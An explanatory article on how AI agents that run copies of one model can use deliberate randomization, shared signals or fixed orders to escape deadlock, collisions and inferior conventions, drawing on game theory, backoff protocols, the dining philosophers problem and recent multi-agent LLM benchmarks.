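# Deliberate randomization by AI agents as a way out of deadlock, retaliation and other bad equilibria

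## Bad equilibria and what a random choice can change

Deliberate randomization means choosing an action by a chance draw, with probabilities set beforehand, instead of always taking the action that looks best. Game theorists have long studied how people, firms and states might use it. It is now also relevant to AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks such as editing files, sending messages and buying things. Operators often run many agents on one model. These agents reason alike, so they tend to make the same choice at the same moment, which is a problem in tasks that require them to make different choices.

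*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes how sixteen copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked on a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each copy picked a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was one giant task, so every copy hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

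Carlini used two remedies in the project. For ordinary tasks he used a fixed rule in which a copy claimed a task by writing a small lock file, and a second copy that tried to claim the same task had to choose another. This rule could not divide a single giant task, so for the kernel he divided the work at random. A test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. The copies could then work on different bugs in different files.

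### Two copies, one file

In a simplified case, two copies of a model want to edit the same file, which has no lock. Each can edit or wait. If one edits and the other waits, the first gets 2 and the second, which can use the finished file later, gets 1. If both edit, they ruin each other's work and lose 4 each. If both wait, each gets 0.

| | Copy B goes | Copy B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy A goes** | −4, −4 | 2, 1 |
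| **Copy A waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may face. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) introduced the idea under the name "equilibrium point". The file game has two equilibria that involve no chance, one where A goes and B waits and one where B goes and A waits. In both, the copy that goes would get 0 instead of 2 if it waited, and the copy that waits would get −4 instead of 1 if it went.

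Identical agents, meaning agents that run the same policy on the same observations, cannot reach an equilibrium in which one goes and the other waits if their policy is deterministic. Either both go or both wait. Both waiting is not a Nash equilibrium, because a copy that went while the other waited would gain 2. But neither copy can switch alone, so both keep waiting as long as their observations match.

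In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) imagines a trillionaire who writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who cannot contact one another, and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies, provided that exactly one of them does. Any sound argument for replying or for staying silent applies to all twenty, so they would all reply or all stay silent. Hofstadter compares this to two schoolchildren a continent apart who both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39 without influencing each other. People are seldom so alike, but software copies can be. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) lists reasons to expect more such similarity, including shared source code and the common practice of training one set of parameters for a whole team.

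Language models showed this pattern in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which had thirteen models play single-round games against copies of themselves. The copies could not communicate, but each was told that the other player ran the same model. Scores were set so that 0 was the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, +1 the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. Copies often did well when they had to match, but several small open-weight models scored below −0.5 when they had to pick different actions. The two hosted frontier models did much better, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on the games that reward differing. Identical agents cannot differ that reliably through private random draws, so something probably distinguished the copies. The test queried them as "Players 1 and 2", which may have been enough, although the paper says the copies had no player index to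 break the tie.

Giving agents different labels does not guarantee that they will coordinate. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports on a test in which agents must clear a shared scene of targets, for instance two agents clearing eight balls within ten steps. The agents choose simultaneously and cannot exchange messages. When they had to choose different targets, they completed no episode at temperature zero, the setting that removes most of the chance from a model's output. Giving them public roles, leader or follower, did not help.

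### When each copy tosses its own coin

A mixed strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a stochastic policy, picks each action with a set probability. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, and that at least one such equilibrium is symmetric. Symmetry matters for identical agents because it means they can all play that equilibrium with the same policy.

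To find it in the file game, suppose that copy B goes with probability *q*. Going then pays copy A −4 with probability *q* and 2 otherwise:

−4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 6*q*

Waiting gives A 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is *q*. A would always choose the option with the higher expected payoff, so it is willing to mix only when the two are equal. That requires 2 − 6*q* = *q*, or *q* = 2/7. The same reasoning holds for B. When each copy goes with probability 2/7, neither can gain by doing anything else, and each has an expected payoff of 2/7, or about 0.29.

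That is better than both waiting and far better than both going, but it is still poor, because both copies wait 25 times in 49 and collide 4 times in 49. If they had coordinated so that one went and the other waited, even the copy that waited would have received 1.

A designer who sets the policy for both copies can do slightly better. Let both go with the same probability *p*. Each copy's expected payoff is

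−4*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 1*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 7*p*²

which is greatest at *p* = 3/14, where it comes to 9/28, or about 0.32. The designer's copies are a little more timid than the equilibrium requires, because each collision hurts two copies and an agent looking after itself counts only one of them.

The 3/14 probability is stable if both copies care about the sum of their payoffs, but not if each cares only about its own. Against a partner that goes with probability 3/14, going has an expected payoff of 5/7 and waiting only 3/14, so a selfish copy would always go. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that when all players receive the same payoff, the best strategy they can all share is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can improve the result by changing its strategy alone.

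They also prove that in a broad class of these games, a best shared strategy that involves mixing is unstable once several agents may shift at the same time. Their example is two self-driving taxis with two trips to serve. It is an equilibrium for both to choose by tossing fair coins, but as soon as one taxi leans toward one trip, the other does strictly better by choosing the opposite trip. The file game behaves in the same way. If A's probability of going rises above 2/7, B does best to wait every time, and then A should go every time. This would help two copies that are able to drift apart, since they end in an orderly equilibrium where A goes and B waits, but it is a problem for anyone who counted on the stated probabilities.

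A bad equilibrium is a stable outcome that is worse for the agents as a group than another one they could reach. The mixed equilibrium of the file game is an example, since it yields a total of 4/7, while an orderly arrangement yields 3. So randomizing can take two agents out of one bad outcome and leave them in another. *Theory of Scene* found a similar result with language models. A higher temperature separated the agents on some steps, but they kept colliding, and the added randomness hurt them in tasks where they had to choose the same target.

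### When both copies see the same coin

If both copies see the same fair coin toss, they can agree that A goes and B waits on heads, and the reverse on tails. They never collide and never both wait, and each expects half of 2 plus half of 1, which is 1.5. The copy due to go would lose 2 by waiting, and the copy due to wait would lose 5 by going, so neither has a reason to cheat.

| How the copies choose | Exactly one goes | Both go | Each expects |
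|---|---|---|---|
| Both always wait | never | never | 0 |
| Separate draws, go with probability 2/7 | 41% | 8% | 0.29 |
| Separate draws, go with probability 3/14 | 34% | 5% | 0.32 |
| One shared fair toss | always | never | 1.5 |

With private randomness, each agent makes its own independent draw; with shared randomness, all the agents see and act on a single draw. Separate draws always leave some chance of a clash, however well the agents choose their probabilities. A shared draw can rule it out, provided the copies can tell which of them is A. If they have no such names, they can assign them at random. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trained agents with one common policy on a game that gives a reward only if two players choose different actions. Each agent drew a random number and broadcast it, and the numbers determined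 the agents' ranking. These agents succeeded every time, while deterministic methods succeeded about half the time, as separate coin tosses would. In a simulated battle, the win rate fell to zero when the researchers replaced the ranking with unstructured noise.

*Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the general theory of such arrangements. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each agent its own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no agent, knowing only its own instruction, gains by disobeying while the others obey. The mediator "can recommend but not enforce behavior" (Farina, 2024, *Setting and equilibria*). An ordinary Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the instructions are independent.

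A traffic light is the standard example. In *Correlated Equilibria*, Roth (2017) gives each of two drivers at an intersection a payoff of 1 for crossing while the other stops, 0 for stopping, and −100 for a crash. If the drivers randomize independently, each stops with probability 100/101 in equilibrium. Each driver's expected payoff is then 0, because stopping always yields 0 and a driver who randomizes must be indifferent between stopping and going. A light that shows green to one road and red to the other, with equal odds, raises each driver's expected payoff to 1/2. The driver facing red stops because the other driver has green and will cross.

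A shared coin does not always beat private mixing. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, analyzes a game of chicken in which two players get 6 each if both yield, 7 and 2 if one holds firm and the other yields, and nothing if both hold firm. Private mixing gives each player 4⅔ on average. A public coin toss to decide which player yields gives only 4.5, because it never lets both yield. A device that picks with equal odds among the three outcomes where at least one player yields, and shows each player only its own move, gives each an average of 5. A player told to yield does not know whether the other will yield too, which makes it safe to obey.

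People seem willing to go along with such devices. In a retrospective also titled *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, Forges and Ray (2024) review laboratory experiments and report that the vast majority of subjects follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to say why.

Tossing a coin doesn't help when each player has one action that is best whatever the others do. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. If a coin toss decided who may defect, each player would get 3 on average, more than from steady cooperation. But the player assigned to cooperate would gain 1 by defecting instead, so the scheme collapses.

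### Deadlock, escalation and inferior conventions

The two copies that both wait are in a deadlock, a state in which each agent waits for another and none can proceed. In an escalation trap, the agents keep acting, but each side's best reply to the other's last move makes both worse off. For example, one agent blocks another's request by mistake, the second blocks a request in return, and each would lose by letting the other's block go unanswered. In an inferior convention, everyone does the same thing and each gains by matching the rest, but all would be better off doing something else together. The economist Brian Arthur described this as lock-in. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarizes his argument as being that an inferior product with mass adoption becomes the better choice for each new buyer. Populations of AI agents form conventions too, and *Indirect tipping*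 (2026) warns that these can be undesirable and that their stability depends on which alternatives are available.

Randomization can break a deadlock by making identical agents act differently. This is called symmetry breaking, and the file game is an example.

Random choice can move a group out of a stable but inferior convention. Suppose two agents use format X, which gives each a payoff of 1, when format Y would give each 2 and a mismatch gives nothing. Neither will switch alone. If each independently tries Y at random one time in ten, both will choose it in about one round in a hundred, and after that both have a reason to stay. Until then, they will mismatch in about 18 rounds of every hundred.

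In conflicts, an agent can scale down a harmful response by imposing it only some of the time. Suppose its only sanction takes 10 points from the offender, and the offence gained 2. Imposing the sanction slightly more than one time in five makes the offence unprofitable on average, and spares everyone the harm of a sanction most of the time. Similarly, a feud can end if an agent randomly lets an occasional injury pass but still usually retaliates.

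### What speaks against it

Others can rely less on an agent that randomizes. If a copy goes with probability 2/7, a human or machine colleague can plan for how often it will go on average, but not for whether it will go on a given occasion. Randomizing can also do more harm than good. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that earn 1 if all take a safe action, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes a special role while the other nine support it. If the robots randomize over who takes the role, they get it right at most 39 percent of the time and otherwise earn nothing, so they should all take the safe action.

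Random choices also make it harder to hold agents accountable. If two copies ruin a file, "the draw came out that way" may be true, but no one can tell from a single bad result whether the policy was sound and unlucky or reckless. Checking a stated probability takes many observations or a record of the draw. A single observation is enough to check whether the copies followed a fixed rule, such as letting the lower-numbered copy go first. In the file game, that rule also earns the pair 3 in total, the same as the shared coin. The coin's only advantage is that it splits the total evenly between the copies.

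## Deciding whether randomness can help

Before setting any probabilities, a designer should ask three questions, in this order. Must the agents do different things or the same thing? Is there a better outcome that they would keep to once they reached it? Does something other than chance already distinguish the agents, such as a fixed order, a role or a message channel? The answers often show that randomizing would have no effect or would do harm.

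### Different actions or the same one?

Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis with two trips to serve. The team earns 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same place. If each taxi tosses a fair coin, the team averages 1.5, which is the best that identical taxis can do. But suppose that both groups of passengers are large and each needs both taxis, so the team earns 1 if the taxis meet and nothing if they split up. Tossing coins then averages 0.5, the worst result of any shared policy, while always driving to the same place earns 1.

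The researchers also searched for the best shared strategy in thousands of computer-generated team games. When the payoffs were random, the best strategy they found mixed actions in 36 to 60 percent of games, depending on the number of players and actions. It never mixed actions when the highest payoffs came from everyone choosing the same action.

It isn't always obvious which kind of situation the agents are in. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms that each use an AI agent to screen the same applicants. Each agent can study either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If both study the same source, they make the same mistakes, and 69 percent of the workers each firm hires are highly productive. If they study different sources, the figure is 73 percent. Both firms do better when their agents differ, even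 though neither firm's task mentions the other firm.

Language models are worse than people at giving different answers from each other. Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 models to name, for example, a city or a color, and rewarded them either for matching another player or for differing. When matching was rewarded, copies of a model gave the same answer 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. When differing was rewarded, copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. Raising the temperature made the models differ more in both tasks, which improved their results when the goal was to differ but worsened them when the goal was to match.

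### How far independent draws can go

*Theory of Scene* gives a limit on what independent draws can achieve. Suppose that *N* agents each pick one of *K* targets, and all draw from the same probability distribution. The chance that they all pick different targets is at most

(1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

To see why, suppose every target is equally likely. The first agent can take any target, the second avoids it with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on. Equal odds are the best case, because favoring any target makes collisions more likely. But the chance that all the agents pick the same target can reach 1, since they can put all their probability on one target.

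| | Best chance that all differ | Chance that all agree, with the same draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 2 targets | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 agents, 3 targets | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| 2 agents, 8 targets | 7/8 | 1/8 |

No model, prompt or temperature can beat this limit as long as the agents draw independently from the same distribution. Sixteen agents choosing among sixteen bugs would all pick different bugs about once in 880,000 tries. With 300 bugs, they would do so about two times in three. So private draws work best when there are many more targets than agents, or when collisions do little harm and the agents can try again.

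Agents with different distributions can escape the limit, but it is harder for them to meet. For two agents, let δ be the distance between their distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the agents never choose the same target. The chance that they differ is at most 1 − (1 − δ)²/*K*, and the chance that they meet is at most 1 − δ. They can therefore be certain to meet only if their distributions are identical. To be certain to differ, they need a δ of 1, which makes it impossible for them to meet, whether the difference between them is fixed or random. If a task has some targets that require the agents to meet and others that require them to differ, no single setting of the randomness will suit it.

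### Is there a better outcome that would hold?

Private mixing fails in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as a shared coin toss does, if each agent cares only about its own payoff. With Aumann's payoffs, if the other player cooperates, an agent earns 2 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If the other player defects, it earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. When the other player cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating yields 2*q* on average and defecting yields 1 + 5*q*. Defecting is better by 1 + 3*q*, which is positive for every *q*. An agent that mixes the two actions gets a weighted average of these payoffs, so any chance of cooperating lowers its payoff.

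The answer changes if one designer sets the policy for both copies and cares only about their total payoff. In this version, two copies that each cooperate with probability 2/3 average 7/3 each, slightly more than the 2 they would get by always cooperating, because a lone defector earns so much. But copies that care about the total are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

Copies of a language model can also do better than mutual defection without a random draw designed into the system. In tests by Sinishaw and colleagues, most open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 on the prisoner's dilemma, above the equilibrium score of 0. This is probably because agents that know they reason alike expect each other to cooperate. A designer who cannot count on this has to change the payoffs, make agreements binding, or have the agents meet repeatedly.

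When agents are stuck in an inferior convention, random trials may lead enough of them to adopt the better one for it to hold. But noise can also move a group into the worse equilibrium.

### Does anything already tell the agents apart?

If the agents must act differently from one another, and a better outcome would be stable once reached, the designer should look for an existing difference between them. For example, numbered copies can follow a fixed order. Even a crude communication channel can be enough. Carlini's compiler project used lock files, and InfoQ (2026) notes that it had no agent in charge of the others.

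Sometimes agents don't need added randomness because their surroundings already lead them to act differently. Patil and colleagues trained agents to gather food that reappeared in random places. These agents did about as well without their random ranking as with it, because the changing scene gave each of them something different to respond to. But such differences may disappear in a new setting. When the researchers moved agents from a simulated battle to a larger one, the agents won about half the time with the ranking and never without it.

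A convention helps only if the agents share it, and models tend to assume that others share theirs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal for free by turning a light on or leaving it off. She can also pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. "On means cat" and "on means dog" would work equally well, but the players have agreed on neither. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, decided that "on" naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that it naturally meant dog.

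If each player picked one of these conventions by tossing a coin, Bob would be right half the time and the pair would average 0. They should remove the wall instead, which earns them 5 for certain. Playing as Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, this fell to about 5 percent. It otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

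Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a self-check, an instruction to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. With this instruction, the models consistently removed the wall. The self-check can also make agents too cautious. In games where players could have built a convention as they played, the agents kept choosing the safe option.

More capable agents may need less help coordinating. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, by Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), agents wrote their strategies as programs and refined them by playing against themselves. These agents achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners on two benchmarks, Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, agents given the conventions that human players use beat earlier methods when paired with an established bot. When a designer can state a convention in advance,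 doing so is a simple alternative to a random draw.

### What worked on DivvyBench

*Theory of Scene* compares several of these remedies on its benchmark, DivvyBench. Two copies of a model have ten steps to clear eight targets without exchanging messages. The targets are balls on a table, areas for drones to survey, or places to search in an apartment. In competitive tasks, an agent clears a target only if the other agent chooses a different one. In cooperative tasks, both agents must choose the same target in the same step to clear it. Mixed tasks have four targets of each kind.

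An episode succeeds only if the agents clear everything. Two agents need at least four steps for a competitive task, eight for a cooperative one and six for a mixed one. A single agent could finish the competitive task in eight steps, so a pair that fails to finish it in ten has done worse than one agent would have. The main comparison tested each method on 150 episodes of each kind, using the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

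| Success rate | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the shared scene, without predicting | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Reject arbitrary conventions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| Predict the other agent | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Derive a division of labor from the scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

All of these agents had a public role, leader or follower. The roles alone helped little because they didn't determine which targets belonged to the leader. Both agents picked the same prominent target, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

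Predicting the other agent helped in competitive tasks even though the predictions were right only about 30 percent of the time, because the agents made progress whenever their wrong guesses happened to separate them. In cooperative tasks, the predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time on the first step, but agents that made no predictions did better. An agent that predicts its own copy mostly reproduces its own reasoning. When several targets stand out equally, the two agents may choose different ones and fail to coordinate.

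The researchers' own method, also called Theory of Scene, had the same inputs as the prediction method. Each agent works out whether a target needs both agents or only one, and ranks the targets in an order that the other agent would also derive. Both agents take the first target in the order when targets need both of them, while the leader and the follower take separate shares when targets need only one. The distance δ between the agents' first choices was 0.78 in competitive tasks and 0 in cooperative ones, so the agents separated only when the task required it.

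This method depends on the leader and follower labels. With them, it succeeded every time at temperature zero, so it needed no randomness. Without any labels, its success rate in competitive tasks at temperature zero fell to 0.7 percent. Raising the temperature to 0.7 brought it to only 12.7 percent, and a temperature of 1 did no better.

*Theory of Scene* goes too far in concluding that randomness cannot replace a distinction between the agents, because the experiment tested only sampling temperature, which leaves the model's most likely choices unchanged. If each agent instead used a random number generator to pick evenly among the remaining targets, they would clear a competitive task in the minimum four steps 27 percent of the time (7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2). Within the ten steps allowed, they would succeed about 98 percent of the time, almost as often as with the researchers' method and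 without any role label. In cooperative tasks, however, the same draws would succeed about once in 1,800 episodes.

A fixed difference between agents can do the same damage. When the researchers showed one agent the list of targets in reverse order, the success rate of agents that made no predictions rose from 40.7 to 94.7 percent in competitive tasks but fell from 96.7 percent to zero in cooperative ones.

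Other tests of temperature give mixed results. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026) reports that a higher temperature spread agents over a wider range of candidates in a shared search, while stronger reasoning made them crowd onto the most informative paths. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), giving group members different temperatures hardly changed how many rounds they needed to solve a coordination game. Temperature may help agents spread out when some overlap is acceptable, but it's a poor choice when a collision does serious harm.

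### Matching the remedy to the trap

The table below pairs each kind of trap with the randomness that may help and with the non-random remedy it has to beat.

| Trap | Randomness that may help | Non-random rival |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents must act differently but all wait or all collide | Private draws if they can retry; a shared draw or random ranking if they cannot | Fixed order, roles with assigned shares, or a lock |
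| Agents must act alike but choose different things | A shared draw among equally good options; private draws make this worse | A common rule, such as taking the first item on a shared list |
| Each side retaliates for the other's last move | Letting an occasional injury pass | Explaining the mistake, or forgiving on a fixed schedule |
| Two agents hold out for one prize | Quitting or refusing with a set probability | Taking turns, dividing the prize, or a rule about who yields |
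| The only available sanction is far larger than the offence | Imposing it with a set probability | A smaller sanction imposed every time |
| Agents simulate each other without end | A small chance of acting without simulating | A limit on the depth of simulation, or a direct comparison of their programs |
| Everyone follows an inferior convention | Occasional trials of the alternative | An announced switch on a set date |
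| One action pays each agent more whatever the others do | None in a single round | Different payoffs or a binding agreement |

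## Breaking ties and sharing capacity among identical agents

### Why identical agents stay tied

Suppose several identical agents must choose one of themselves to do a job. They run the same program, start in the same state and act in step. In the first round they all do the same computation and send the same message, so they all receive the same messages and end the round in the same state. The same thing happens in every later round. If one agent ever declares itself the leader, the others do too, at the same moment. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic program can avoid this, however many messages the agents exchange.

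Random draws can break the tie, because agents that draw different numbers are no longer in the same state, but at least some of the draws have to be private. In *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021) analyze a model in which each agent gets its random bits from one source, and several agents may share a source. If the agents communicate by posting unsigned messages on a common board, they will eventually elect a leader if and only if at least one agent has a source to itself. Two agents that share a source receive the same bits and stay in the same state forever, so neither can become the only leader. Sixteen agents that share eight sources in pairs will therefore never elect one. If fifteen agents share one source and the sixteenth has its own, the sixteenth will eventually post something different from the rest, and they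 can all accept it as leader.

Private channels between the agents make it easier to elect a leader. The agents can then do so whenever the numbers of agents on each source of randomness have no common divisor greater than 1. Suppose two agents share one source and three share another. The two pair off with two of the three, and their partners withdraw. That leaves a group of two and a single agent, which becomes the leader. With groups of two and four, the same procedure leaves two groups of two, and the agents may stay tied.

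Shared sources of randomness are a practical risk because computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same keys for secure login. Copies of an agent started from one saved snapshot could likewise share a seed, and would then draw the same random numbers. An operator who relies on private draws should check that each copy has its own seed.

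### Claiming at random and backing off

The simplest use of private draws is to let each agent claim the job with some probability *p* in each round. If exactly one agent claims it, that agent gets it. If none or several do, they all try again. With *n* agents, the chance that exactly one claims the job is

*np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

because any of the *n* agents can be the one that claims, and the other *n* − 1 must all hold back. This is greatest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it equals (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1). For two agents that is 1/2, for four it is 0.42, and as *n* grows it falls toward 1/*e*, or about 0.37. The average number of rounds until the first success is 1 divided by the chance of success in each round, so it never exceeds *e*, about 2.7 rounds, however many agents there are. Long waits are rare. Even a very large group has only about a 1 percent chance of still being tied after ten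 rounds.

This requires the agents to know roughly how many they are. The table shows what happens to sixteen agents that use the wrong probability.

| Each agent claims with probability | Exactly one claims | Average wait in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.02% | 4,096 |
| 1/8 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 1/16 | 38% | 2.6 |
| 1/32 | 31% | 3.2 |
| 1/100 | 14% | 7.3 |

An agent that misjudges the size of its group by a factor of two does only slightly worse. Acting far too often is much worse than acting far too rarely, so an agent that is unsure of the group's size should guess high, which makes it act less often.

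Binary exponential backoff lets agents find a suitable probability without knowing the size of the group. An agent first tries at once. If it collides with another agent, it tries again in one of the next two time slots, chosen at random. The number of slots doubles after each further collision, to four, then eight, then sixteen. With sixteen slots, the agent picks each one with probability 1/16, which is the best value for sixteen agents. If only two agents are competing, they collide again with probability 1/2 on the first retry, 1/4 on the second and 1/8 on the third, so all three retries fail with probability 1/64.

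The random choice of slot is essential. If identical agents simply waited two slots, then four, then eight, they would collide every time.

Goldberg and Lapinskas (2022), in *Instability of backoff protocols with arbitrary arrival rates*, note that Ethernet and the internet's TCP/IP protocols use variants of this method, and that Google Drive and Amazon's cloud service AWS tell users to apply it in busy periods. But suppose new agents keep arriving at random, each with one message to send, and each learns only whether its own message got through. David Aldous conjectured in 1987 that no backoff protocol is then stable at any positive arrival rate, meaning roughly that none can keep the backlog of unsent messages under control indefinitely. Goldberg and Lapinskas proved this for all backoff protocols outside one narrow special case, and *The Instability of all Backoff Protocols* (2026) proves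 it for all of them.

Stable backoff protocols exist for a fixed set of agents that each keep a queue of messages. Backoff is therefore a reasonable choice for a standing team of agents that sometimes want the same file. A service that receives an endless stream of new agents should also have a queue or a limit on admissions, although at low arrival rates the backlog may build up too slowly for anyone to notice.

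Even when backoff works well, it takes longer than a fixed order. If sixteen agents each need one turn, and in every round each agent still waiting claims with the ideal probability, they need about 38 rounds on average, compared with 16 if they are numbered and go in order.

### The dining philosophers

Some tasks require two resources at once. For example, an agent may have to lock two files before it can move text from one to the other. The standard model is Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem. Philosophers sit around a circular table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbors. A hungry philosopher needs the chopsticks on both sides but can pick up only one at a time. If all the philosophers pick up their left chopstick and hold it while they wait for the right one, they deadlock.

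Identical dining philosophers who act in step never eat, even if each is told to put the first chopstick back when the second is missing. They all pick up the left chopstick, find the right one gone, put the left one back, and start over. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, prove that no deterministic rule works if the philosophers are identical, start in the same state, and have no central coordinator. In their proof, the philosophers take turns around the table, one step each per round. If they are all in matching states at the start of a round, they are still in matching states at the end. They cannot all eat at once, so none of them ever eats.

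Lehmann and Rabin solve the problem by adding a coin toss:

1. A hungry philosopher tosses a fair coin to choose left or right.
2. She waits until the chopstick on that side is free and picks it up.
3. If the other chopstick is free, she picks it up too, eats, and puts both down.
4. If it is not free, she puts the first one down and goes back to step 1.

A philosopher waits only while holding no chopsticks, so the philosophers cannot get stuck in a circle in which each holds the chopstick the next one needs. The coin tosses prevent them from picking up and putting down chopsticks in step forever. Suppose Plato sits to the left of Aristotle, and their tosses have Plato reach left first and Aristotle reach right first. Each starts with the chopstick farther from the other, and the one between them is the second choice of both. Lehmann and Rabin show that if the whole table were in a lasting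 deadlock, such a pair would have at least an even chance of breaking it within two more tosses each. Such pairs keep forming. If five philosophers all toss again, there is at least one such pair unless all five coins match, which has a probability of one in sixteen. The probability that everyone goes hungry forever is therefore zero.

This holds even if an adversary decides who moves next and knows every past toss but cannot foresee future ones. The result does not limit how long a meal takes to arrive, but PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for a tool that checks probabilistic systems, gives a bound by Lynch, Saias and Segala. If no hungry philosopher waits more than one time unit for her next step, someone starts eating within 13 time units with probability at least 1/8. Repeating that bound gives an average wait of at most 104 units, whatever the adversary does.

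The guarantee does not cover each philosopher individually, and Lehmann and Rabin show that an adversary can arrange the moves so that all but one starve. They prevent this with a courtesy rule. Each philosopher signals when she is hungry, and each chopstick records which of its two users ate last. A philosopher may not choose a chopstick as her first if the neighbor who shares it is hungry and she ate more recently than that neighbor. With this rule, every hungry philosopher eventually eats with probability one.

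Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, show that both versions of the method fail when the resources connect the agents in arbitrary ways. They propose a different algorithm, in which philosophers give their forks random priorities. Real agents rarely share files in a circle, so a proof for the round table may not carry over to them. Such proofs are also easy to get wrong. Lehmann and Rabin admit that theirs is "only the last one in a sequence of incorrect proofs".

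A simpler solution exists if the agents or the resources are numbered. Every agent can pick up its lower-numbered resource first, which makes a circle of waiting agents impossible. It also works if one philosopher reaches in the opposite direction from the others.

### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested copies of language models on the dining philosophers problem. In the main test, five philosophers acted simultaneously and could not communicate. In each of up to 30 time steps, a philosopher could grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release its forks or wait. An episode counted as a deadlock if at some point every philosopher held exactly one of the two forks needed to eat, or if time ran out before everyone had eaten enough.

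| Player | Deadlock | Meals per time step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| Uniformly random moves | 13.3% | 0.303 |

Random players deadlocked less often than any of the five models. With only 20 or 30 episodes per player, the difference from GPT-5.2 could be due to chance, but the differences from the other four are too large for that. However, three of the models produced about 50% more meals than random players, who often release forks they need.

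The researchers then tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that did worst, and changed its instructions or let the copies talk before acting. The fairness score is 1 when all philosophers eat equally often.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per time step | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.146 | 0.83 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% | 0.141 | 0.88 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 | 0.69 |
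| Predict what the neighbors will do | 5.0% | 0.585 | 0.62 |
| "Symmetry-breaking" prompt | 0% | 0.275 | 0.51 |
| Fixed order for picking up forks | 0% | 0.733 | 0.41 |

The success of the "symmetry-breaking" prompt can't clearly be credited to randomness, because the prompt doesn't mention a coin or a probability. The version printed in the paper's appendix tells every philosopher not to always grab at once when both forks are free, to sometimes wait for a turn or two, especially early in the game, and to act after a long wait. Hasan and BusiReddyGari say in one passage that the prompt instructs agents to randomize when they commit to a fork. In another, they attribute its low number of meals to an asymmetric rule that leaves philosopher 0 with less food, but the printed prompt has no rule for philosopher 0.

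So this test did not use Lehmann and Rabin's procedure or any other designed random draw. The copies had to differ in when they chose to wait, and that difference could have come from random sampling in the models or from the names in their prompts, since each copy knew which philosopher it was. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is also compatible with a true deadlock rate as high as 16 percent. How well language models would do with a designed random draw remains untested here.

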